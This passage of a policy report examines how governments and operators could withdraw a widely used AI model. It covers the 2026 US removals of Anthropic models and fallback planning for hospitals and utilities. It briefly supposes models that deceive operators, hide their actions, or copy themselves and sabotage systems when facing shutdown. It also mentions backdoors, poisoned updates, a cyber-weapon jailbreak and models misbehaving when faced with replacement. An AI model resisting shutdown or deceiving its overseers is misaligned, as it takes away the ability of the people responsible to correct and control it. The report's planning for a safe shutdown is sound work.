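| Australian ministerial direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, the asset must be critical under the Act |
| Australian incident powers | Yes | Yes | Mostly, because the incident must affect a critical asset |
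| UK emergency regulations | Yes | Yes | No |

In Australia, critical infrastructure status makes it easier for the government to turn a system off as well as to keep it on. The US Defense Production Act is more suited to keeping a system on, because Congress wrote it to get goods and services delivered. When the US government wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

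Australian and British ministers would also have trouble making a foreign developer keep a service going. They could fairly easily order a local data centre to stop running a model, but an order to keep running it might have little effect if the weights and engineers were in California.

### Would an order survive in court?

An order to keep supplying the Pentagon with an unchanged model that is still on sale would probably survive a court challenge. An order to bring back a model withdrawn for safety looks somewhat more likely to fail, unless the government could show an urgent military need that no other model could meet. An order to retrain a model would probably fail. These are rough guesses, because judges have had few chances to interpret the relevant parts of the Act.

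Even an unlawful order could keep a model running for a while. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A developer could also ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but would have to obey the order while waiting for a decision unless the department excused it.

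Truman took over the steel mills on 8 April 1952. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April, but an appeals court let the government keep control until the Supreme Court's decision on 2 June, 55 days after the takeover. At the invented 0.5% daily chance of disaster used earlier, keeping a model running for 55 days would carry a risk of about 24%. If a judge blocked the order after a week, the risk would be about 3%.

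A developer with good evidence of danger would have a better claim to quick relief than one that was only losing money, since money can be repaid. But judges usually give weight to military claims of urgent need, and in 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on naval sonar training partly for that reason. The government might also rely on secret evidence that the developer could not fully answer.

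A judge might seek a compromise, such as letting the Pentagon keep the model on a closed network while the developer withdraws it from everyone else. That would protect most of the public from an ordinary fault. It would be less reassuring if the model had been hiding its actions, because the model would still be helping the military plan operations.

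## What happened when the US government removed frontier models in 2026?

The US government acted twice in 2026 to remove Anthropic's frontier models from use. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to do so. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from all its customers within hours. Officials cited national security both times, though people who worry about giving AI a protected status tend to expect it to be the reason for keeping a model on.

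### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The Pentagon used the Claude Gov version from March 2025. One of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

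*Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (Capacity, 2026) reported that Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified networks. The Pentagon had no second one ready when the dispute began. Officials seem to have recognised the problem late. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) described defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic was and how exposed they would be if they lost access.

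### The order and the reasons for it

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, Trump told US agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out only for agencies like the Pentagon, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. So the government considered the company too risky for its contractors to deal with, but still expected it to supply the military until the autumn.

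Congress wrote the law behind the label to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national-security system or otherwise subvert it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Claude was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation.

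Anthropic rebutted that last claim in the lawsuit with undisputed evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what troops ask the model. Government lawyers then argued instead that the real danger was a poisoned update. Anthropic can only update Claude by supplying a whole new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss the problem.

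The worry about updates is more reasonable than the first one, because a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic.

### What the civilian agencies did

Most of the civilian agencies in the lawsuit cut off Claude within hours or days. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform on the day of the order. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

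The removal was fast, but the agencies had prepared little. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that had to remove a dangerous model would need to know these already. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Pausing is a good fallback for research that can wait a month, but it would not help a hospital ward.

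Some of the disruption reached private companies. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that the government's actions had left contractors' "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to re-engineer their products. The associations had reason to stress the harm because they wanted the court to rule against the government, but a contractor that had built Claude into its software would certainly have had to do some work to replace it.

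Lin suspended the civilian ban on 26 March, after about four weeks. These agencies were able to stop using Claude quickly, but the ban was too short to show what they would have lost over a year.

### Why the Pentagon needed seven months

Before the ban, Defense One reported that replacing Claude would take the Pentagon months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said it would take more than a month just to start the move away from Anthropic. On 20 March, Capacity reported that users had warned the full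 replacement could take 18 months.

The military was using Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran at the time. Amodei told reporters that he did not want troops to be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Fortune (2026). Switching off such tools is most harmful in wartime, so removing them at once might have been more dangerous than keeping them for a few months, even if officials sincerely distrusted the company.

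A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", but the magazine explained that reworking everything people have built around the old model is harder.

Suppose an analyst has Claude summarise intercepted messages and pass the results to a mapping program. An engineer could switch the request to another model in an afternoon, but the new model might leave out a place name that Claude would have kept, or return the date in a format the mapping program cannot read. Somebody has to find these faults, rewrite and retest the instructions, and then do the same for every other task.

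The testing is also slow for a good reason. According to the district court, evaluators give a military model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. They must decide what counts as good enough for each task. A model that makes fewer mistakes overall might still make a new kind of mistake that staff have not learned to look for, so the staff need retraining as well. Skipping these steps would have saved months but left the Pentagon with an unchecked replacement for the model it distrusted.

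Some users slowed the process. Air Force Times (2026) reported on 19 March that staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, and that some stalled while others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Waiting made sense if they thought a deal was close, and Michael himself had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "I think we are very close here". The same could happen in a safety shutdown, because staff who expect the model back in a month will put off replacing it.

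In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, which cited a memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

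The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. The report came 220 days after Trump's order. If a dangerous model had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each day, the invented figure used earlier, leaving it on for that long would carry a 67% risk.

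The Pentagon could probably have removed Claude in less than seven months. Officials chose a six-month schedule from the start because nobody claimed that Claude was about to do something terrible. The lawsuit also left people unsure whether the ban would last. If Michael is right about Maven, the best-known military use of Claude ended well before the rest. In an emergency, commanders could have switched Claude off sooner and accepted slower work. The 18-month warning now looks too pessimistic, and people who liked Claude had a reason to give a high number. Still, the Pentagon missed its own deadline despite a direct order from the president.

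The quality of the replacements is hard to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the removal and was unlikely to say otherwise. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the military's unclassified AI platform lacked features such as agents and access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

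The removal may also have had a large gap. The district court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. If the reports are right, at least one military agency was adopting a new Anthropic model while the others were removing the old ones. Agencies can apparently get around even a ban announced by the president when they badly want a capability.

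### Two rulings on two designations

Two courts ruled on the supply-chain label within a month of each other and reached opposite results. Both rulings can stand because Hegseth had designated Anthropic twice, under different laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that the case there concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains for federal purchasing. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national-security systems.

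On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the Fifth. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond section 3252, because the law did not let him stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic and he had not explained which milder measures he had considered.

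On 25 September the appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that he had not broken the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. News outlets reported the decision as upholding the ban, as in Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026).

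Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from purchases under the 2018 law, but do not let it forbid defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. Lin's ruling also stops agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department from carrying out the president's ban. It does not require anyone to buy Claude, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. So even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have put Claude back on military networks.

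The two courts disagree about whether the government violated the Constitution, since Lin found illegal retaliation and Katsas found no violation. That disagreement may not last, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

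In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In a dispute over a dangerous model, similar deference would make it easier for the Pentagon to remove the model, but judges would probably defer just as much if the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

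Lin also had to decide whether to cancel the section 3252 designation or send it back to the Pentagon to correct. Courts consider how much disruption a cancellation would cause. She cited an earlier case in which judges left an environmental decision in force partly because cancelling it might have led to blackouts. The government showed no such harm here, so she cancelled the designation.

This rule could help keep a dangerous model running. Suppose an agency unlawfully ordered a developer to keep serving hospitals that had no fallback. Cancelling the order might cut the hospitals off, so a judge would have a reason to leave it in force for a while. The judge would not have that reason to leave an unlawful shutdown order in force, because cancelling it would restore the service. Dependence would make an unlawful order to keep a model running harder to overturn than an unlawful order to stop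 it, even if no statute mentioned AI.

One of Anthropic's statutory claims failed against five of the civilian agencies, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, because Anthropic had not shown that their suspensions were final decisions. Anthropic still won against those agencies on constitutional grounds. A temporary suspension is therefore somewhat easier to defend in court, though it does not protect an agency that acts for an improper reason.

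Lin also did not accept that the government had lacked time to hear from Anthropic before acting. It had negotiated with the company for months and then given itself another six months to remove the product. Officials who had just discovered that a model was deceiving its operators would have a much better argument for acting before hearing from its developer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

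Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By Anthropic's account, the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it cannot reliably sort its users by nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago. A business account might have hundreds of users, and the customer's software might pass along requests from thousands more. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all these people on a Friday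 evening.

The government has never published the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) and Rozenshtein, the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the law's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence from then on, without first consulting the public. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

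This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Whether the law allows this depends on what Anthropic would be exporting.

The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are technology in the ordinary sense. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that they might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. That would be a serious flaw in a safety order. If a model has been hiding its actions, the people who understand it best should be able to examine it while everyone else is locked out.

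The government could also treat the model's answers as the export. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one of these tools, that answer might count as an export. This theory would justify blocking particular answers, but officials would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous ones to justify blocking all foreign use.

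The broadest theory is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. This is the weakest of the three, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Just Security also describes the letters as a tool for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but the government's public complaint about Fable 5 concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic might have had a decent case in court. It complied at once, and access returned from 1 July, 19 days after the order, so no judge has had to decide whether the theory is right.

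Reports of serious disruption during those 19 days are scarce, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had released Fable 5 earlier in June and customers had used it for less than two weeks. Most of them could go back to what they had used in May. Few hospitals change their record-keeping software within two weeks, though a company that had rushed to build a product on Fable 5 would have lost money.

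### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could give someone a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

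Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the tester had used it to find a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before Fable 5 came out. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right because the evidence is not public. If Amazon was the partner, its involvement makes the government's account somewhat more credible, since a large investor in Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in the company's best product. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the ability itself was the danger. It would make more sense if the other models had better safeguards. Hegseth made the government look less impartial by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever".

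The secrecy also made it hard to know what would end the suspension. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other developers should expect the same treatment. Amodei himself had written that month that the government should be able to block unacceptably risky models, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Sending a secret letter about a disputed flaw to a company that was already suing the government weakened the case for such a power.

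If Anthropic's account is correct, the government took two of the world's best models away from everyone for 19 days because of a minor problem. That is a real loss, although the company got its models back. If Sacks is correct, the suspension blocked access to a dangerous tool while people worked on a fix. Officials who order even a short, reversible withdrawal should have to show someone their evidence.

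### Why one removal was so much faster

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude at civilian agencies | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in service | About two years | Varied; available across government from August 2025 | Less than two weeks for Fable 5 |
| Depth of integration | Deep, including classified networks and Maven | Apparently shallower | Slight |
| Substitutes | Several rival models, but none ready on classified networks at first | Rival models | Anthropic's other models and rivals |
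| Time to switch off | About seven months | Hours or days for most | Hours |
| Legal basis | Supply-chain designations under two laws | The president's directive | Export controls, probably through an "is informed" letter |
| Reversal | One designation cancelled, the other upheld; the Pentagon completed the removal | Court injunction after about four weeks | Access restored from 1 July |

The civilian agencies are the most useful comparison for the Pentagon because they received the same order about the same company on the same day. The president gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of its work. Most of the later delay had practical causes too, such as testing, rewiring and the shortage of approved substitutes. Litigation and reluctant users also contributed, though their effects cannot be separated using the table. But no law required the Pentagon to keep Claude,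 and neither court ordered it to.

National-security law made the June withdrawal faster. An ordinary regulator might have had to propose a rule, invite comments and defend its reasoning first, whereas the Commerce Department sent a letter. But the letter worked within hours only because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the running copies and chose to obey.

The order also acted as a kill switch partly by accident. It was aimed at foreigners, and Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship. A developer that adds good identity checks could comply with the next such order and leave the model running for millions of people. That might be acceptable if the worry is a foreign hacker, but it would be useless against a model that was itself the danger, since such a model could do as much harm in the United States as abroad.

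Both cases are evidence that a government will sometimes switch off a model it considers important to national security. The Pentagon depended on Claude and used it in a war, but still removed it. The government also cut off worldwide access to two frontier models even though, as Rozenshtein notes, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. That risk gave officials a reason to settle quickly, a reason that would have been stronger if thousands of businesses had been relying on Fable 5 for a year.

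But these are only two cases, and several conditions made removal easier. Rival models were available both times, and officials were not asking anyone to manage without AI. Both orders targeted a company that the administration was already fighting, so political pressure to protect a large American firm was weaker than it might be for a favoured supplier. No one alleged that either model was acting against its operators, and neither Claude on Maven nor Fable 5 on 12 June resisted removal.

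The government was also the one demanding removal each time. If Anthropic had discovered in March that Claude was deceiving the analysts who used it, the company would have been asking the Pentagon to give up its only approved model during a war.

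## How can a widely used model be withdrawn without stopping essential services?

The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude partly because it started preparing only after the order. To prepare, a hospital or water company needs a register of what uses the model, a limit on how long each service can go without it, and a fallback. It also needs to plan how to withdraw the model in stages, practise doing so, and know how to restore service afterwards. European and British financial firms already have to do several of these things for their technology suppliers, but few organisations seem to do them for AI models.

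### The case for preparing now

Pendleton and colleagues spent a year studying how AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. A model failure at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but the failure of an AI control system at a water company could cut off the water supply.

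Their main recommendation is to build resilience into AI now, using practices engineers already know from introducing other risky technologies. They warn that waiting will make it "both difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course", partly because AI will gradually displace the workers who could have stepped in. They also think the AI boom can fund these measures, but only for a limited time. Kolasky, one of the three, is more specific in *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on.

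The warning that fallbacks will cost more to add later is a forecast, but it is convincing for contracts and buildings. A hospital can get a fallback cheaply while several vendors are competing for its business. It will have to pay much more once it has signed with one of them and closed its old records office.

### A register of who uses what

Each entry in a register should link an essential function to the software that performs it, the model inside that software and the cloud service that runs the model. It should also record what the model can do without human approval, because stopping a model that can open a valve is more urgent than stopping one that only drafts letters.

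Under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, banks already keep a register of their technology contracts. A regulation listed by the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) sets standard templates for the register. Banks use them to record whether a service has an exit plan, whether they have identified an alternative supplier, and which subcontractors are involved. The service types a bank can choose from include software licences and several kinds of cloud computing, but none is specific to AI models. A supervisor could therefore find every bank that buys from Microsoft, but could not easily tell which of them use a particular OpenAI model through Microsoft.

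New York has started something closer to an AI register. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission began auditing AI use by gas, water and electric companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the companies must explain twice a year how they use AI and whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning. Their first reports were due within 60 days. If the commission asks for nothing more, it won't know which companies to contact when a developer withdraws a particular model. Requiring the name and version of each model would mostly solve this.

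The United States has no national register of AI dependencies. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a way to track them across sectors, and reports that more than 90% of federal workers use AI or plan to. Dependencies are harder to track when a model is built into another product. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how frontier AI changes security risks in infrastructure, recommends an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models, data and software inside a product. A hospital could then demand this list from the vendor of its record-keeping software.

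However, a national register would help an attacker, since it would show which model to attack to disrupt the most hospitals. Regulators might do better to let each company keep its own register in a common format, and to collect only the information they need to spot heavy reliance on one model.

### How long each service can wait

British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption the firm could allow before causing intolerable harm. The tolerance must include a time limit. For example, a bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for at most a few hours. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

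A firm setting its tolerance for disruption has to assume that the service has already failed, so managers can't justify a generous limit by arguing that failure is unlikely. The tolerance applies to the essential function, so a bank that loses its fraud-screening model stays within its tolerance if payments keep moving safely by some other method.

A hospital could set limits in the same way. It might tolerate a few minutes without automatic warnings about dangerous drug combinations, a few hours without drafted notes and two weeks without help with billing. Some limits are too short for people to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing loads on a power grid, which can take milliseconds. The only useful fallback there is another automatic system, preferably a simple one without AI.

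A time limit can also create pressure to restart too early. In 2022, the Bank of England tested how financial firms would respond to corrupted payment data and concluded that resuming payments within the time limit could sometimes do more harm than missing it. The same would apply to a hospital that switched a deceptive model back on to meet its four-hour limit.

Rules like these are rarer outside finance. The federal rules that protect electronic health records require American hospitals to have a plan for operating in an emergency, but a hospital can replace testing the plan with another measure if it documents why.

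### What DORA's exit strategies can and cannot do

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires financial firms to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover risks including the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the provision, *Article 28.8*. The law also requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested", as quoted by Unified Compliance, a database of legal requirements.

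RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* says the practical test is whether a firm can end a service without exceeding the function's maximum tolerable downtime. DORA sets no single deadline for this. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* warns that a service can be legal to terminate but still "operationally immovable".

DORA has a large gap when it comes to safety shutdowns. It requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. That is sensible when a bank is changing suppliers over price or quality, but a developer that has withdrawn a model because it is dangerous can't keep running it for another six months, so a bank whose exit plan relies on the transition period effectively has no plan for a safety shutdown.

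There is little evidence on how well these plans work. Orbiq, a compliance vendor, reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit strategies that were too generic and untested. Orbiq has an interest in reporting this because it sells a template to fix the problem, but the finding is plausible. British outsourcing rules set comparable expectations, according to Kiteworks' *Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks*.

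Replacing a computer system can disrupt services even after years of preparation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system, mostly over one weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them lost access to online or mobile banking, and the bank did not fully return to normal until December. TSB had run some of its most important tests at only one of its two data centres. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Replacing an entire banking platform is a much bigger job than replacing a model, but moving customers in smaller groups would have exposed the faults while they affected fewer people.

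### Notice periods and saved weights

Developers give warning before an ordinary model retirement. Anthropic's published policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice, and Amazon has generally promised at least six months for models on its Bedrock service. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o.

All of these notice periods are too long in an emergency. At the invented 0.5% daily chance of disaster used earlier, leaving a model on for two weeks carries a risk of about 7%, and leaving it on for sixty days carries a risk of 26%. Customers should therefore plan for no notice, which is close to what happened with Fable 5. It would be more useful for the developer to promise an emergency alert that customers' software can read automatically and an older model kept ready to take their requests.

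Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. But to restore a service from those weights, the developer also needs the software that ran the model, enough available chips, and engineers who remember how it worked.

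### Cutting the riskiest uses first

A staged withdrawal starts with the uses that could do the most harm, usually those in which the model acts without approval. The operator might first remove the model's ability to run programs, send messages or control equipment, then limit it to giving advice, and finally turn it off. The four oversight modes that Sharma and Pursiainen describe could serve as steps: full automation, supervision by someone who can interrupt, approval before each important action, and people setting the goals and limits.

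Suppose 0.4 percentage points of the 0.5% daily risk come from uses in which the model acts by itself, and 0.1 from everything else. If the operator stops those uses immediately and takes 20 days to move the rest to a fallback, the chance of disaster during that time is about 2%, compared with nearly 10% if everything stays on. The operator avoids most of the danger without taking the model away from every ward at once.

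Withdrawing a model from its riskiest uses first works only if engineers know which uses those are. A model that has been deceiving its monitors could also do damage by giving bad advice, especially to tired staff who have learned to trust it. The first cuts might also alert it that a shutdown is coming. If engineers suspect that it would respond by copying itself or sabotaging systems, they should simultaneously cut every connection that would let it do so, even if that causes more disruption.

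Most of the technical tools for withdrawing a model in stages already exist. Cloud providers can revoke permissions separately, and engineers routinely release new software to a few users before everyone else, a process an operator can run in reverse. But there is usually no agreed order in which to cut off users. It is better for a hospital, for example, to decide before a shutdown whether cardiology or billing loses access first.

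### Practice

Netflix provides some of the best evidence that practice helps. The company regularly and deliberately switched off parts of its own service, and its larger exercises moved all traffic out of an Amazon region. In September 2015 a real fault hit DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, the same database and region that failed in October 2025. Netflix's engineers had already practised moving traffic many times, and the company reported only a brief interruption when it moved its traffic elsewhere. This is the company's own account, and interrupting a film is less serious than delaying surgery. Netflix was also moving to copies of the same software, which is easier than moving to another model.

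Hospitals and power companies have fewer chances to practise working without the model because they never close. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the conditions that security researchers tend to overlook. A hospital could start by turning the model off in one ward for an hour on a quiet day, with extra staff standing by. Later drills could cover a whole site, then a night shift, and eventually come without warning. Managers should record how long each task took and whether anyone secretly used another chatbot.

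Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulation and exercises, partly because people make worse judgments under stress and information overload. A drill can also reveal dependencies missing from the register, with fairly little disruption. For example, a hospital might turn off a model listed only for writing letters and find that the pharmacy's labels stop printing.

### Turning a model back on

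A model should also return to service in stages, because thousands of customers returning at once could stall the recovery, as reconnecting servers did in Amazon's October 2025 outage. If the developer has repaired the model by retraining it, its answers may differ, so customers should rerun their tests before relying on it.

Operators also have to check the old model's work. If it was hiding some of its actions, its past notes, orders and payment decisions are all in doubt. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Such a utility could restore service without knowing whether the model had changed a setting. Keeping detailed logs where the model can't alter them is probably the cheapest preparation on this list.

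There is no agreed standard for when a withdrawn model may return. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back after 19 days without seeing the government's conditions. An operator with a good fallback can wait for a proper answer about the old model's return, or never go back to it.

### A hospital group on a Friday evening

Suppose a group of four hospitals uses one model to draft emergency doctors' notes, sort referral letters, and run an agent that orders routine tests and books beds. On Friday evening, 40 emergency patients arrive every hour, and 30 doctors are on duty. Each patient takes 45 minutes of a doctor's time, including four minutes to check the drafted note. At 6 p.m. the developer withdraws the model without notice.

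| Time | No fallback | Practised fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | Error messages appear. Staff assume the network is down and phone the IT desk. | An alert names the model. The duty manager opens the register and closes the agent's access to hospital systems. |
| 6:10 p.m. | Doctors begin writing full notes themselves. | Doctors switch to a short form that they have used in drills. |
| 6:30 p.m. | The software vendor confirms that the model is gone. Nobody has a list of the agent's unfinished tasks. | A second model starts drafting notes. Two nurses work through a list of the agent's unfinished tasks. |
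| 8:00 p.m. | A nurse discovers that the agent never ordered some blood tests. About nine extra patients are waiting. | The nurses have placed the missing orders. About three extra patients are waiting. |
| Midnight | About 28 extra patients are waiting. Managers ask ambulances to go elsewhere. | About six extra patients are waiting. |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Managers are still phoning for extra staff and looking for paper forms. | A doctor checks a sample of the night's notes and finds that the second model sometimes leaves out allergies. Staff correct the notes. |
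| Monday, 9 a.m. | Referral letters have piled up, including some for suspected cancer. | Clerks sort the urgent letters by hand and leave the others until Wednesday, within the agreed limit. |

The queue grows because writing a full note takes each doctor ten minutes instead of four, which raises the time needed per patient to 51 minutes. Thirty doctors can then see about 35 patients an hour, while 40 arrive. The hospitals would need four more doctors just to stop the queue from growing.

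With the fallback, the short form takes seven minutes and checking the second model's notes takes five. Once the second model is running, thirty doctors can see about 39 patients an hour, and one more doctor would be enough to keep up. The numbers are invented, and real emergency departments get quieter overnight. But a model that saves only six minutes per patient can be hard to withdraw if the hospital has already used the saved time to manage with fewer doctors.

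The missing blood tests are probably more dangerous than the queue because they are harder to notice. The fallback group avoided this danger with a list, which required almost no resources.

### When the second model fails too

A fallback model might have the same fault as the model it replaces, because developers use similar data and training methods, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, meaning that organisations that look independent can fail together because they share a component. Suppose a fallback model has a 5% chance of being unavailable for ordinary reasons and a 20% chance of sharing the fault that led to the withdrawal. It would then have about a 24% chance of being unusable. A hospital should therefore choose a fallback from another developer, run the same safety tests on both models, and keep a manual procedure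 for its most urgent tasks.

The two models may also run in the same cloud. *When banking AI meets cloud failure* (Sandle, 2026) argues that a bank's AI systems must remain under control when the infrastructure around them fails. A shared cloud matters less in a safety withdrawal than in an outage, because the cloud is usually still working. It also makes switching easier if the provider offers both models. It becomes a serious problem if officials have to close the data centre or if the dangerous model has broken into the cloud provider's systems.

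Capacity could be a bigger problem. In June 2024, a criminal cyberattack disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals could not match patients' blood at the usual speed. They relied more on type O blood, which is safe for most people, and the extra demand helped cause a national shortage weeks later. If a popular model were withdrawn, its customers would likewise all turn to the same few rivals, which might not have enough chips to serve them all. Developers could agree in advance to serve hospitals and emergency services first.

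### Paying for it

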